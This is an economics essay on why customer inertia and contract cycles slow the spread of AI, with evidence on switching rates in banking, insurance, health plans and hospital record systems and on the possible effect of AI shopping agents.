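Suppose 5 percent of households move to a better insurer each year, and 30 percent of households then hand the decision to agents that switch 60 percent of the time. In the first year, 21.5 percent of all households move. After five years about 45 percent have moved, compared with 23 percent without agents. If the first year's rate had continued, the total would have been 70 percent. The pace slows because nearly all the households with agents have switched by then, while the rest still move at 5 percent a year. Further gains would depend mainly on more households adopting agents, which they can do without waiting for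 a contract to end. But the people keenest to use an agent may already have been shopping around, in which case agents would add less than this. Suppliers can also obstruct agents, for instance by insisting on a phone call from the policyholder.

### Is diffusion "cope"?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejected the view that businesses barely use AI because technology takes time to spread. "I think this is cope," he wrote, arguing instead that the models could not yet do the work.

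Patel's argument rests on a comparison with hiring. Companies hire people constantly, even though they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, bad hires are expensive, and good ones take months to learn the job. An AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could start as many more as it liked. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could join an economy immediately in the same way that skilled and enterprising immigrants do. If AI were that good, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions.

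Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as an excuse to dismiss AI. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast."

His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which developers can easily set up and start using. Even so, individual developers and young start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food-sales company does. The large company's legal department has to approve the product, which also has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers have to be persuaded to spend, say, $50 million, then explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Some large customers now find the product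 so useful that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, and they are moving faster than when Anthropic sold them plain access to its models.

That last remark is weak evidence that customers decide sooner when the product is more useful. Anthropic offered a more useful product to the same kind of customer and got a quicker answer. But Amodei was describing his own sales, and by then customers had also had longer to get used to AI and to Anthropic. Still, his list of delays doesn't include waiting for a contract to expire. Claude Code is an overlay that mostly goes in alongside the tools developers already have, so the delays come from getting approval and persuading people to use it.

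He also appears to have acted on his belief in the delay. He thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to follow, or conceivably five. He gave this uncertainty as a reason to buy less computing power than his technical forecasts would justify, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company.

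By the end of the exchange, Patel and Amodei disagreed only slightly. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei accepted that AI was not yet at the level Patel had in mind. Neither thought AI's slow uptake at the time showed that a much more capable AI would spread slowly.

The hiring comparison works best for an AI that can take over a whole job, using the same software and answering to the same manager as a person would, because the company can then keep almost all its existing systems. The comparison is weaker when the company has contracted the work out. The manufacturer that outsourced its invoicing until December 2029 has no invoicing job to give an AI or a person until then. Immigrants also arrive one at a time, in jobs that already exist, and many wait years for a visa or a licence to practise. An employer can hire one person without changing the rest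 of the department, but hiring a thousand would require changes.

### A scenario in which friction disappears

AI agents and new entrants cause most of the economic damage in Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the Substack piece that prompted Citadel Securities' reply about recursive adoption. The piece is a fictional investment memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. Citrini labels it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it still worried investors, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of one week's fall in the stock market to it.

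The story starts with software renewals. Coding tools become good enough for a competent developer to copy the main functions of a mid-sized software product in weeks, and an executive facing a $500,000 renewal considers building a replacement in-house. Little changes at first because companies set their 2026 budgets in late 2025. At the mid-year review, one buyer tells his supplier that he has been talking to OpenAI about replacing it. The salesperson had planned to raise the price by 5 percent, but they settle on a 30 percent discount.

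Even the best-known scenario of rapid disruption therefore depends partly on when companies set their budgets. The discount in that scenario would reduce the price of a $500,000 contract to $350,000 instead of $525,000. That is a serious loss for the supplier, but the customer still uses the same software and the economy produces no more than before. A credible threat to leave can lower prices and profits years before customers replace their software, so the share prices of software companies would reflect AI's effect before economic output did.

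In the scenario's 2027, AI agents run in the background on people's phones. They cancel unused subscriptions and look for a new insurance policy every year, which wipes out the 15 to 20 percent of premiums that insurers earn from passive renewals. Estate agents' commissions collapse once software can match their knowledge of the market. The AI agents also learn to avoid the fees of card companies, whose "moats were made of friction," according to the memo.

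Citrini's firms also pay for AI as the double-payment example requires. One that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, and it didn't have to wait for equipment to depreciate.

John Loeber's *Contra Citrini7* argues that Citrini7 underestimated institutional momentum, and it uses one of Citrini7's own examples, estate agents, to show this. People have been predicting the end of the estate agent for twenty years, and websites such as Zillow and Redfin should have been enough to bring it about. Yet when Loeber and his wife bought a house, the transaction still required them to use an agent, who made about $50,000 for around ten hours of filling in forms and coordinating the parties. Loeber had also built and sold a company that moved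 insurance brokerages from manual service to software, and the experience convinced him that everything takes much longer than expected, even when people already expect delays.

People still use estate agents, which is hard to explain if a big enough gain makes people switch. The alternative would save them an enormous amount and has existed for years, and no old contract is in the way because every house sale is a fresh decision. But Loeber blames regulatory capture as well as inertia, and he says he had to have an agent. If so, better AI might do little here until the rules change, though an AI agent could do a great deal in markets where customers are merely tired or busy. The older property websites also left most of the work to the buyer, which an AI agent would not.

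Loeber expects AI to make his own work obsolete one day. He welcomes it in business software, which he describes as a sector where customers are slow to switch and many products are bad, so better competitors can now challenge them. He disagrees with Citrini mainly about speed. He thinks parts of the economy will take off at different rates, nearly all of them more slowly than in Citrini's scenario.

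### What would show that the wait is shrinking

If better AI shortens the wait, the clearest sign would be buyers leaving contracts before they expire and writing off working systems, most often where AI replaces labour. One test would be to take a single kind of contract and compare buyers for whom AI saves only the licence fee with buyers for whom it also saves a large wage bill. Going by the double-payment example, the second group should leave early or pay for two products at once, while the first waits. If both groups leave at the same rate, something other than the size of the gain is making them leave. Reopened contracts are weaker evidence, because clients who renegotiate, like those in the IT-services deals that HFS Research described, may only want a better price from the same supplier.

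Shorter contracts would also support the argument, since buyers who expect much better AI next year should refuse to sign for five years. If every new contract from today ran for one year, the five-year contracts already in force would still expire at 20 percent a year. Those buyers would reach their first decision no sooner than before, but would then decide every year. With p at 25 percent, 54 percent of the market would have converted after five years, compared with 25 percent if buyers kept signing five-year contracts. The change would appear in data on new contracts long before it appeared in data on existing ones.

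The argument also predicts that buyers switch more often when the AI alternative offers a larger gain. Testing this would require knowing, for many products, how much better the alternative is and what share of buyers choose it when they decide. Rising AI use wouldn't settle the question, because buyers can add AI overlays while renewing every old contract on schedule. A high switching rate in one fast-moving market, such as programming tools, wouldn't settle it either, because the gain there is large but leaving is also easy. Markets where leaving is hard or rare would provide better evidence, because a large gain would have to overcome that inertia.

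## Insurance and banking: customers who rarely move

Banking and household insurance are good places to test whether a better offer can overcome inertia, because customers can usually leave cheaply. Most motor and home policies last a year, and the owner of a current account can close it on any working day. Many customers stay much longer than their contracts require, though how long varies a great deal between the two industries and between countries. If contracts were all that kept customers, a bank or insurer that fell behind on AI could lose most of them within a year or two.

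### How long depositors stay

The most detailed evidence on banking is American. Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, used data on account openings and closures at more than 900 banks and found that only 5 to 15 percent of depositors open a new account in a year. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 12 million accounts at 89 banks and credit unions, the average account lasted eight or nine years. Large accounts and business accounts turned over faster, while accounts held by people over 65 turned over more slowly.

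Fixed-term deposits also turned over faster than current accounts, by about five percentage points a year. They mature on a known date, when the saver has to decide what to do with the money, whereas current accounts never come up for renewal. In banking, then, customers with a contract term move more often, although such terms are usually a reason to expect delay.

Only 17 percent of account closures came from customers who said they were leaving for better rates, services or fees. The most common reason banks recorded was that the account had fallen idle and the bank had closed it. Moving house and death together accounted for more than 20 percent of closures.

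If every newly opened account went to an AI-based bank, the turnover formula would give a half-life of 4.6 years at 15 percent a year and 13.9 years at 5 percent. Both figures are probably too short, because customers who open a new account don't always move their banking to it. In a J.D. Power survey reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Are Your Clients Soft Switching to a New Investment Account* (2025), more than half of the checking accounts that Americans opened in the third quarter of 2025 were additional ones, 25 percent replaced an old account, and 23 percent belonged to people who had no checking account before. Of the customers who added or replaced an account, 72 percent went to a different bank. According to the ABA Banking Journal, 54 percent of the accounts they opened there became their main account.

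Multiplied together, these figures suggest that about 30 percent of new checking accounts become the main account at a new bank. On that basis, between 1.5 and 4.5 percent of depositors move their main account each year, and half of them would take 15 to 46 years to move. The estimate is rough because it applies one quarter's survey answers to bank records from other years. It also leaves out people opening their first account, whom an entrant can win without persuading them to leave another bank. But entrants don't always win them. In the second quarter of 2026, Chase opened 11.2 percent of new checking accounts, more than any other bank brand, and eMarketer's *National banks reclaim account-opening share from fintechs* says this helped end two quarters of gains by fintechs.

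Counting accounts misses some of the movement of money, because a customer can have a salary paid into the same bank for decades and keep the savings elsewhere. eMarketer's *Banks are leaking deposits to competitors* reports that 20 percent of American bank customers had moved money out of their main bank in the previous three months, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

### Why banks pay loyal customers less

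Egan and colleagues explain the banks' behaviour with a model in which each depositor is either awake or asleep in a given year. Those who are awake compare banks and pick the one that suits them best, while the rest stay where they are. Depositors may be asleep because of inattention or the effort of searching or moving, and the model does not distinguish between these reasons. Using two different methods, the researchers estimate that about 94 percent of depositors are asleep each year. Even if every depositor who woke up chose an AI-based bank, it would take between eleven and twelve years for half of all depositors to switch.

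In the main version of the model, a bank pays all its depositors in a local market the same rate. It can "invest" by paying a high rate to attract the few people looking for a bank, or "harvest" by paying a low rate to the many who are not.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion in deposits. Raising its rate by a tenth of a percentage point for a year costs $1 million, and $940,000 of that goes to customers who would have stayed anyway. If the higher rate brings in an extra $10 million, the bank earns only about $68,000 on it in the first year, at the average margin of 0.68 percent. But the new depositors rarely move either. If 6 percent of them leave each year, the bank earns about $1.1 million from them over time, before discounting, which roughly covers the cost of the higher rate.

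The incentive to harvest would, by itself, make margins very wide. In the simplest case, where a bank has the same share of awake customers as of all customers, it adds φ/(1 − φ) times the margin the bank would charge if everyone were awake, where φ is the share of customers asleep. With φ at 94 percent, that is nearly 16 times. But banks also want customers who will stay for years, so the actual margin is only about twice what it would be with everyone awake (0.68 percent against 0.32).

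The revised paper attributes 57 percent of the average bank's deposit franchise value, the present value of all its expected profits from deposits, to depositors' sleepiness. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026), puts the total franchise value for US banks at about $1.6 trillion in 2022, compared with about $600 billion if no depositors were sleepy.

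Banks with poor service depend most on customers who rarely switch. In the earlier version, inertia accounts for 62 percent of franchise value at a bank in the 25th percentile for service quality and 52 percent at one in the 75th. If only some banks used AI to give much better service, inertia would protect the others most.

### Do larger gains wake depositors?

When interest rates rise, depositors lose more by staying put, but only a few more of them move. After the US Federal Reserve raised short-term rates above 5 percent, the average deposit margin in 2023 was 1.27 percent, about four times its level when rates were near zero. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, a summary of the same research, each one-point rise in short rates cuts the share of inactive depositors by 0.4 percentage points. A five-point rise would therefore cut the share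 from about 94 to 92 percent, and the half-life from more than eleven years to a little under nine. The turnover rate would rise by only a third, even though banks' margins roughly quadrupled.

This is some of the best evidence on whether a larger gain speeds up turnover, and it supports the view that change will be slow. But the sums at stake are small for most people. A margin of 1.27 percent on a $5,000 balance is $64 a year, which many customers might reasonably ignore. Customers with more to gain seem to move more. Turnover was 7.2 percentage points higher among accounts that opened with more than $50,000 than among otherwise similar accounts.

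Deuflhard (2018), in *Quantifying Inertia in Retail Deposit Markets*, found similar inertia among Dutch savers between 2005 and 2008. Small banks were offering high rates, and savers could empty most accounts at any time, yet only 6 to 8 percent switched accounts each year. The average saver behaved as if switching banks cost €464 a year and switching accounts within the same bank cost €360. The median saver's cost was about half as large. Changing accounts within a bank involves little paperwork, so most of this inertia cannot come from the difficulty of leaving the bank. Banks took advantage of the inertia by paying less on older accounts. On a €10,000 balance, a five-year-old account paid 0.64 percentage points less than a new one, or €64 a year.

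Inattention probably explains much of why bank customers rarely move their money. Lu and Wu (2026), in *Banking on Inattention*, examined the transactions of more than 26 million American depositors. They compared how quickly people moved their salaries, which arrive on a known date, and their tax refunds, which do not. Refunds stayed in low-interest accounts much longer. The people who were slowest to move refunds also withdrew less when the Federal Reserve raised rates, and banks with more inattentive customers paid them less interest. Lu and Wu calculate that a 10 percent fall in inattention would reduce the value of American banks' deposits by about $186 billion, and they suggest that digital banking could cause such a fall.

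Digital banking can make it easier both to find a better bank and to stay with the old one, and the evidence so far on whether it increases switching is mixed. In Deuflhard's data, frequent users of online banking were more likely to switch. In the American records, accounts with online access turned over less than others, apparently because customers who moved to a new town could keep them.

### Insurance customers get a yearly prompt

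In Britain, a large share of insurance customers leave their insurer at renewal. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, used policy records from British insurers in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Of the customers with a policy in 2022, 40 percent of motor customers and 25 percent of home customers did not renew it with the same firm in 2023. These shares include some people who gave up insurance. At those rates, the half-life of a customer relationship is about 1.7 years for motor insurance and 2.8 years for home insurance.

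Between 33 and 35 percent of motor insurance customers whose policies renewed automatically left each year, compared with 49 to 54 percent of those who had to renew for themselves. Some of that gap must come from differences between customers who accept automatic renewal and those who don't, but it still suggests that automatic renewal matters as much as the length of the contract.

Before 2022, many British insurers raised the price a little at each renewal for customers who seemed unlikely to leave, a practice known as price walking. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* found that 6 million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. From January 2022, the regulator barred insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. It also required them to let people cancel automatic renewal the same way they had bought the policy.

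Before the rule, renewing home insurance customers paid £95.38 more than new ones on average, and afterwards the gap fell to £49.17. In motor insurance, where long-standing customers are lower risks, new customers had paid £20.76 more than renewing ones, and that gap grew to £109.19. To separate the rule's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared policies whose prices insurers had raised over successive renewals with policies whose prices they had not. They estimate that the rule cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. They found no significant effect on home premiums.

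The rule against exploiting inertia hardly changed how many customers left. Between 2020 and 2022, attrition fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor. Newer customers left slightly more often, which Chan and colleagues attribute to easier cancellation. Long-standing customers, whom the rule helped most, left slightly less often because they had less to gain by leaving.

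The rule could also help an AI-based entrant. An established insurer that wants to match the entrant's low price for new customers must now offer the same price to similar customers who are renewing. Like the bank in the example, it would give most of the discounts to people who were not thinking of leaving.

American drivers often compare insurers but switch much less often. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Insurance Demand Meter* (2026) shows that customers sought other quotes for 47.3 percent of motor policies in the year to the first quarter of 2026, a record. In JD Power's *Signals Intelligence for Personal Lines Insurance* (2026), the motor shopping rate for the second quarter was 12.6 percent and the switching rate was 4.5 percent, so about one shopper in three changed insurer. For home insurance, the rates were 7.1 and 2.5 percent. If the same share of motor shoppers switch over a full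 year, about 16 percent of motor policies change insurer annually. At that rate, half of policies would have moved after a little over four years.

Increased shopping for auto insurance has not always led to more switching. IA Magazine's *Half of Personal Auto Policies Were Shopped in Past Year* reports that shopping volume grew by 35.7 percent from 2022 to 2025, while the share of customers staying with their insurer fell by 4.7 points. Most of that fall came before 2025, and the share then levelled off even though people kept comparing prices. JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) reports that shoppers now collect an average of 3.5 quotes, the most in the study's history.

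LexisNexis attributes the boom in insurance shopping to rising premiums, and its slowdown partly to premium cuts. Customers seem to react more to an increase in their own bill than to a rival's lower price. If AI cut costs and premiums across the industry, fewer people might shop around, and the insurers that used AI best could find it harder to win customers from the others.

Customers probably switch term life insurance less often than some other kinds, because a policy often fixes the premium for ten years or more, based on the buyer's age and health at signing. Someone who bought a policy at 35 and considers switching at 45 will get quotes based on their current age. If those quotes are twice the old premium, an AI-based insurer would have to halve its price just to match the old policy. That would be difficult because much of the premium pays for expected deaths, which better software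 does not prevent.

Businesses usually buy insurance through a broker and renew it yearly. The broker can move a client to another insurer, so the client's relationship with the broker may last much longer than any policy. Selling AI to brokers could be the quickest way to reach these clients, though Loeber's experience with brokerages suggests that even this would take time.

### Using AI behind the relationship

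Customer inertia slows the movement of business from one firm to another, but established banks and insurers can still use AI to answer calls, assess claims or check for fraud. Customers who have not switched firms in years may therefore already be dealing with AI.

Suppose two banks each serve half of a market at the same cost. One uses AI to cut its costs by 40 percent and the other does nothing. The cost of serving the whole market falls by 20 percent before any customer moves. If the 6 percent of the second bank's customers who reconsider their bank each year all go to the first, the saving reaches about 25 percent after five years. Inertia delays only the part of the gain that depends on customers moving, and if both banks adopt AI, none of the gain depends on that.

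Customer inertia weakens the pressure to adopt AI. The table shows how many current customers a firm would still have after five years if it lost them at the rates above and won no new ones.

| Market | Customers lost each year | Customers left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| US bank deposits, if everyone who wakes up leaves | 6% | 73% |
| US motor insurance (rough estimate) | 16% | 42% |
| UK home insurance | 25% | 24% |
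| UK motor insurance | 40% | 8% |

These figures understate how many customers would stay, because those most likely to switch leave first. Even so, a British motor insurer that attracted no new customers would soon be in trouble, while an American bank in the same position could last for years. If competition for customers were the main reason to adopt AI, British motor insurers should adopt it sooner than American banks.

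A bank whose customers rarely switch still has a reason to cut costs. If it saves $10 million a year with AI, it can keep most of the money, because few depositors will leave if it doesn't pass the saving on. Competition matters more when a bank uses AI to improve service, because only customers who are paying attention will choose a bank for better service. Inertia should therefore push established firms towards using AI to save money.

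Insurers can also use AI to keep customers from leaving. Verisk's *The Future of Auto Insurance Retention*, a page promoting the data company's own products, recommends that insurers look for signs that a customer may be about to shop around. For example, when a household adds a new driver, the insurer could immediately offer a good-student discount. The market study that led to the British rule found that most firms already used complex pricing methods to identify the customers least likely to switch. Better prediction would also help insurers identify them, where the law allows it.

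### What AI agents have changed so far

Economists' estimates suggest that the AI agents in the Citrini scenario, which shop for insurance every year, would address a major obstacle to switching insurers. In *Quantifying search and switching costs in the US auto insurance industry*, Honka (2014) estimated that finding and comparing insurers cost customers between $35 and $170, while switching itself cost about $40, and found that search costs were the main reason customers stayed with their insurer. András Kiss studied the effect of a public awareness campaign on motor liability insurance and also concluded that customers' ignorance can be a major obstacle to switching.

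JD Power's *Auto Insurers Struggle to Maintain Seamless Interactions Across Channels* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Americans shopping for motor insurance had used AI tools, and that they were more than 1.3 times as likely to switch as other shoppers. Even if AI caused that whole difference, switching would be only about 10 percent higher than without it, which would cut the half-life of American motor policies from about 4.8 years to 4.4. The true effect may well be smaller, since keen shoppers are probably more likely to try AI.

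JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers' Auto and Home Insurance* (2026), a second survey, covering both motor and home insurance customers, found that 37 percent of those who used AI to research insurance changed their policy as a result. That change could be a higher deductible with the same insurer. Only 19 percent of those who used AI followed its guidance exactly. About as many used an insurer's own AI tool as used an outside one, and insurers have little reason to design tools that send customers to a rival.

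These surveys cover people who ask AI for advice and then decide for themselves. None measures switching by AI agents that act for the customer. Customers were least comfortable using AI to change their current policy, process claims or handle service inquiries.

The nearest thing to a trial of universal comparison is Brazil's car insurance market, where human brokers gather the offers. Policies last a year and do not renew automatically, and drivers must buy through a broker, who shows them offers from several insurers, usually including their current one. In *Drivers of Switching in Autoinsurance*, Perrone and Valiati (2025) studied 81,389 of these renewals from 2021 and 2022, with data on both the offers customers accepted and the ones they turned down.

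About 30 percent of the drivers changed insurer. For 52 percent of all the drivers, the existing insurer made the cheapest offer. Of the roughly 39,000 who saw a cheaper offer from a rival, about three in five switched, and the other 16,040 stayed and paid more. Some of those who stayed may have had good reasons, since an insurer known for handling claims well kept many customers despite charging more. Drivers who had made a claim in the previous year were more likely to leave.

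Perrone and Valiati show that researchers who see only the policy a customer chose will overestimate inertia, because some people who stay have already been offered the best deal. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI agents. If agents checked every policy every year, insurers would have to make competitive renewal offers, and many customers would pay less without moving. Switching rates would then understate the agents' effect and overstate how quickly AI-based insurers could grow. In Brazil, where every customer in the study could compare offers, the half-life at a switching rate of 30 percent a year would be about 2.3 years. That is much shorter than in American banking and slightly longer than in British motor insurance, where customers have to compare offers themselves.

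An agent that does more than advise needs permission to act. It has to identify itself as the customer's representative, see the old policy or account, cancel it and pay the new supplier. The British cancellation rule makes part of this easier, because an insurer that sells a policy online must also let the customer stop its renewal online. Britain's open-banking rules let licensed firms read a customer's account and start payments with the customer's consent. But moving a main bank account also means redirecting a salary and every regular bill. An agent that moves spare cash to a better savings account each month would avoid most of that work. The customer would keep the old account, but the bank could lose much of the money in it.

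*The End of Deposit Inertia?* (Buckingham, 2026), written for the consultancy Curinos, argues that digital services and stronger competition are already reducing depositors' inertia and that AI agents may add to the pressure. The American rate for inactive depositors offers little evidence on the forecast about agents, because Egan and colleagues' deposit records end in 2023, before such agents existed.

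If agents led most sleepy depositors to move their money, banks would lose stability as well as profit. Egan and colleagues find that sleepy depositors made banks significantly less likely to default during the banking turmoil of 2023. In the earlier version of their paper, they estimate that without such depositors, the probability of default at the three largest American deposit-taking banks would have been more than 20 percentage points higher during the 2022–2023 rate rises. Bank regulators may therefore hesitate to let millions of agents move deposits at the same time, even if they want savers to earn better rates.

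## Health care: yearly choices, long-lived systems and quick additions

Health care's insurance plans, contracts and equipment are renewed or replaced at different speeds. Americans can usually change their insurance plan once a year. Insurers and hospitals agree prices in contracts that often run for about three years. Hospitals may keep a scanner for a decade, and an electronic record system, which holds patients' histories, orders and bills, for at least as long. AI that depends on changing one of these has to wait for the next renewal or replacement, but a hospital can add other kinds of AI within weeks.

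### Choosing a plan once a year

Bank customers may ignore better offers because so little money is at stake. Health insurance is a harder test of customer inertia, because the wrong plan can cost thousands of dollars.

In 2013 the economist Benjamin Handel published a study of a large American employer that had changed its health plans and made every employee choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, although premiums had changed considerably. New employees had no existing plan to keep, so their choices showed what people wanted at current prices. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel describes two groups of about 1,500 newcomers with almost identical demographics. The group that joined when premiums rose was much less likely to pick comprehensive insurance than the group that had joined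 a year earlier, many of whom now had it by default. Using a model that accounted for health and attitudes to risk, he estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

Some people who seem to stay in a health plan out of inertia may have a good reason to stay, such as a doctor who belongs to only that plan's network. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, tried to separate inertia from such reasons, using records from a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts. They followed the same people through several large price changes, which let them hold each person's lasting preferences constant. They estimated the cost of switching at $102 to $186 a year with their most flexible method and $591 with a more restrictive one. Standard methods gave $989 to $1,527 on the same data. Many customers left the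 largest plan when it raised its average annual premium from $701 to $1,171, and it then cut the premium to $554.

If Pakes and colleagues are right, an AI-based insurer could win many customers with a lower price. Customers who stay with their insurer to keep a doctor would switch only if the new insurer had a contract with that doctor.

Other people stay in plans that clearly hurt them. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, assigns many low-income members a default drug plan at random. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) uses this to compare people whose default suited them with people whose default did not. The two groups were almost equally likely to choose a plan for themselves, even when accepting a poor default meant taking substantially less medication. Because chance decided who had most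 to gain from switching, this is stronger evidence than the banking data that a larger gain need not speed up turnover. However, these members may find comparing plans especially hard, and an AI agent that compared plans for them might help them more than a better plan would.

Across whole markets, health plans turn over slightly more slowly than American motor insurance. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) covers choices in California's marketplace from 2014 to 2018. About 87 percent of people who stayed in the market kept the same insurer from one year to the next, which implies a half-life of about five years. Turnover is similar in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Meyers, Ryan and Trivedi (2023), in *Trends in Cumulative Disenrollment in the Medicare Advantage Program, 2011-2020*, found that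 48 percent of members who were not also on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, had left their contract after five years.

### What makes people choose again

Medicare members can change their coverage every autumn, and the average member can choose from 35 Medicare Advantage plans for 2027. Yet 65 percent of members did not compare their options for 2025, according to *Medicare Open Enrollment and Coverage Options* (2026) from KFF, a health-policy organisation.

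Higher bills seem to get more people to actively choose a plan. Enhanced federal subsidies for marketplace insurance expired at the end of 2025. In the enrolment season for 2026, the number of returning customers who actively chose a plan rose from 9.4 to 10.7 million, and the number whose plan renewed automatically fell from 10.8 to 8.8 million, according to CMS's *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* (2026). The active share rose from about 47 to 55 percent. The lost subsidies probably don't explain all of the increase, because the government had also removed many improperly enrolled people, who would otherwise have counted as returning customers.

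Insurers can also force members to choose new coverage by leaving a market. From 2018 to 2024, such exits pushed about 1 percent of Medicare Advantage members out of their plans each year, but the figure rose to nearly 7 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2026, according to Healthcare Dive (2026). If another 12 percent left by choice each year, as they did in the 2010s, the half-life of plan membership would fall from about five years to about three. Members who lose a plan can pick any other insurer in their area or return to traditional Medicare, so the new business may not go to insurers that use AI well.

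Agents or brokers already assist many marketplace customers, and they helped with 76 percent of the 10.8 million active plan choices on the federal website for 2026. Some abused the role, and after a rise in complaints the government stopped brokers from changing a customer's enrolment without the customer's involvement. It also cancelled coverage that about a quarter of a million people had never agreed to. An AI agent that switches plans for a customer would probably also need proof of consent, which would bring back some of the effort it was supposed to remove.

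### Whether less inertia is good for the market

If AI agents made everyone choose carefully each year, generous plans could become unaffordable because of *adverse selection*, in which people who expect high medical bills buy the most insurance. Suppose a comprehensive plan has 50 healthy members who cost $2,000 a year each and 50 sick members who cost $10,000, for an average of $6,000. If 30 healthy members notice that a basic plan would suit them better and leave, the average cost rises to about $7,700. The premium goes up, and more healthy members leave. Handel found this effect when he simulated plan choices at the employer he studied. Reducing inertia improved individuals' choices but doubled the existing welfare loss from adverse selection.

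Saltzman and colleagues found the opposite for California in NBER's *Buyer Inertia and the Cost of Health Insurance* (2021). They estimated that ending inertia would lower premiums by 13.2 percent and make people better off by $902 a head each year, even though adverse selection would get worse. California's insurers have market power and charge more when they know customers won't leave. When the researchers assumed insurers could charge only their average cost, premiums fell by just 0.5 percent. California also makes insurers with healthier customers compensate those with sicker ones, which limits the adverse-selection spiral. Without that rule, the estimated gain was $658 a head. AI agents would therefore help customers most in markets with few insurers and strong compensation rules. An employer that offers its staff several plans may meet neither condition, and it might have reason to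 discourage the use of AI agents.

### How American hospitals got electronic records

Hospitals rarely replace a record system, because doing so means moving patients' data, retraining all their staff and rebuilding the connections to laboratories, pharmacies and billing. In 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract of up to ten years for a new record system. When it halted the rollout in 2023, the system was running at only five of its more than 170 medical centres.

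Yet American hospitals bought record systems quickly once the government paid them to. According to MeriTalk's *Nearly all hospitals have electronic health records, study finds*, 9.4 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008 and 12.2 percent in 2009. That year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and use them in specified ways. The News Tribune reported that the payments could reach $27 billion over ten years, with up to $44,000 per doctor under Medicare or $63,750 under Medicaid. From 2015, Medicare also paid less to those who had not complied. By then 83.8 percent of hospitals had a basic system.

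About 3 percent of the hospitals without a basic electronic system adopted one in the year before the law, and about 25 percent a year did afterwards. In the turnover model, the half-life, or the time for half of the remaining hospitals to adopt, fell from about 22 years to two and a half. Some of the acceleration would probably have come anyway, since one year is a short baseline and products were improving. Still, a ninefold change is hard to explain without the money and the deadline. Doctors' offices, which also received payments, moved more slowly. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* gives their adoption rate as 17 percent in 2008 and 78 percent in 2021.

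Most of these hospitals were buying their first full electronic system, so they did not have to abandon one they had already paid for. A subsidy for replacing working systems with AI-based ones might need to be much larger to have the same effect. The law also bunched the purchases together. If most hospitals signed ten-year contracts between 2011 and 2015, their renewals would have fallen between 2021 and 2025, when AI was only beginning to be useful. A supplier of an AI-based record system would then have to wait until the 2030s for the next round of renewals.

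Adoption figures measure how many hospitals have electronic records, not whether the records made hospitals more productive. The share also depends on the definition of adoption. In 2015, 96 percent of hospitals possessed a system that met federal standards, but only 84 percent had adopted at least a basic one. Clinicians with the software still had a great deal of clerical work. A 2016 study found nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct care, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Without a comparison with paper, that figure doesn't establish whether electronic records added to the work or merely failed to reduce it.

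### AI that writes the notes

AI companies have found a large market in this paperwork. An *ambient scribe* listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician checks and signs. It is an overlay, so it doesn't require replacing the record system.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, an Emory University study, covers the 2,784 American hospitals that use software from Epic, the largest vendor of record systems. By June 2025, 62.6 percent belonged to a health system that had installed an AI scribe or was installing one. Those hospitals alone make up more than a quarter of all American hospitals. After adjusting for other differences, adoption was 70 percent among nonprofit hospitals and 29 percent among for-profit ones. It was also higher at hospitals with stronger finances.

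Health systems can install a scribe very quickly, but clinicians may still use it for only a minority of visits. On 15 January 2025, Vanderbilt's hospitals and clinics switched one on for more than 2,400 clinicians at once. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that 20.1 percent of visit notes included its text by the end of March. Similarly, *Beyond human ears* describes a large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million patient encounters over 14 months, or about 25 encounters per physician a month.

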